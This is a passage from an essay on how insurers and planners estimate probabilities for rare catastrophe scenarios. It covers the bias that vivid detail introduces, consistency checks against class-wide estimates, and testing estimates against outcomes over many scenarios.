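A common objection to all these methods is that vivid stories make rare events seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but cannot make it more likely. A radiological attack somewhere in the United States must be at least as likely as one in Atlanta, though the Atlanta story may feel more plausible. Carpenter and colleagues recommend detailed stories because they expect detail to make loss estimates more precise, but it could also make probability estimates worse.

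Planners can reduce this problem by first estimating the probability of the whole class of events. Suppose underwriters give 20 separate attack scenarios a 1% chance each per year. Together, these imply about one attack every five years. If the same underwriters put the chance of any such attack at only 2% per year, their estimates conflict, and they have to lower the individual figures or raise the total. This check exposes probabilities that the stories may have inflated, though it can't show which estimate is right.

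Critics also object that the estimates can't be checked against outcomes, which is largely true for a single rare event. Suppose an underwriter gives a catastrophe a 1% chance per year and a critic gives it 0.1%. Thirty years without the catastrophe would be only 1.3 times as likely under the critic's estimate as under the underwriter's. A large set of estimates is easier to test. If underwriters gave 100 independent scenarios a 1% annual chance each, about 30 events should happen in thirty years, compared with three at the critic's rate. In practice, this test works best for moderately harmful events, because testing estimates of catastrophes this way would mean waiting for many catastrophes to happen. Underwriters who judge small events well may still misjudge large ones.

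Scenarios based on past cases also require judgement. British planners had to judge how far a new disease would spread, and nobody could test that judgement until Covid-19 arrived. An invented scenario with a stated probability at least gives critics a number to challenge. Planners who leave out an event because it has no precedent are effectively giving it a probability of zero, usually without having to defend that figure.
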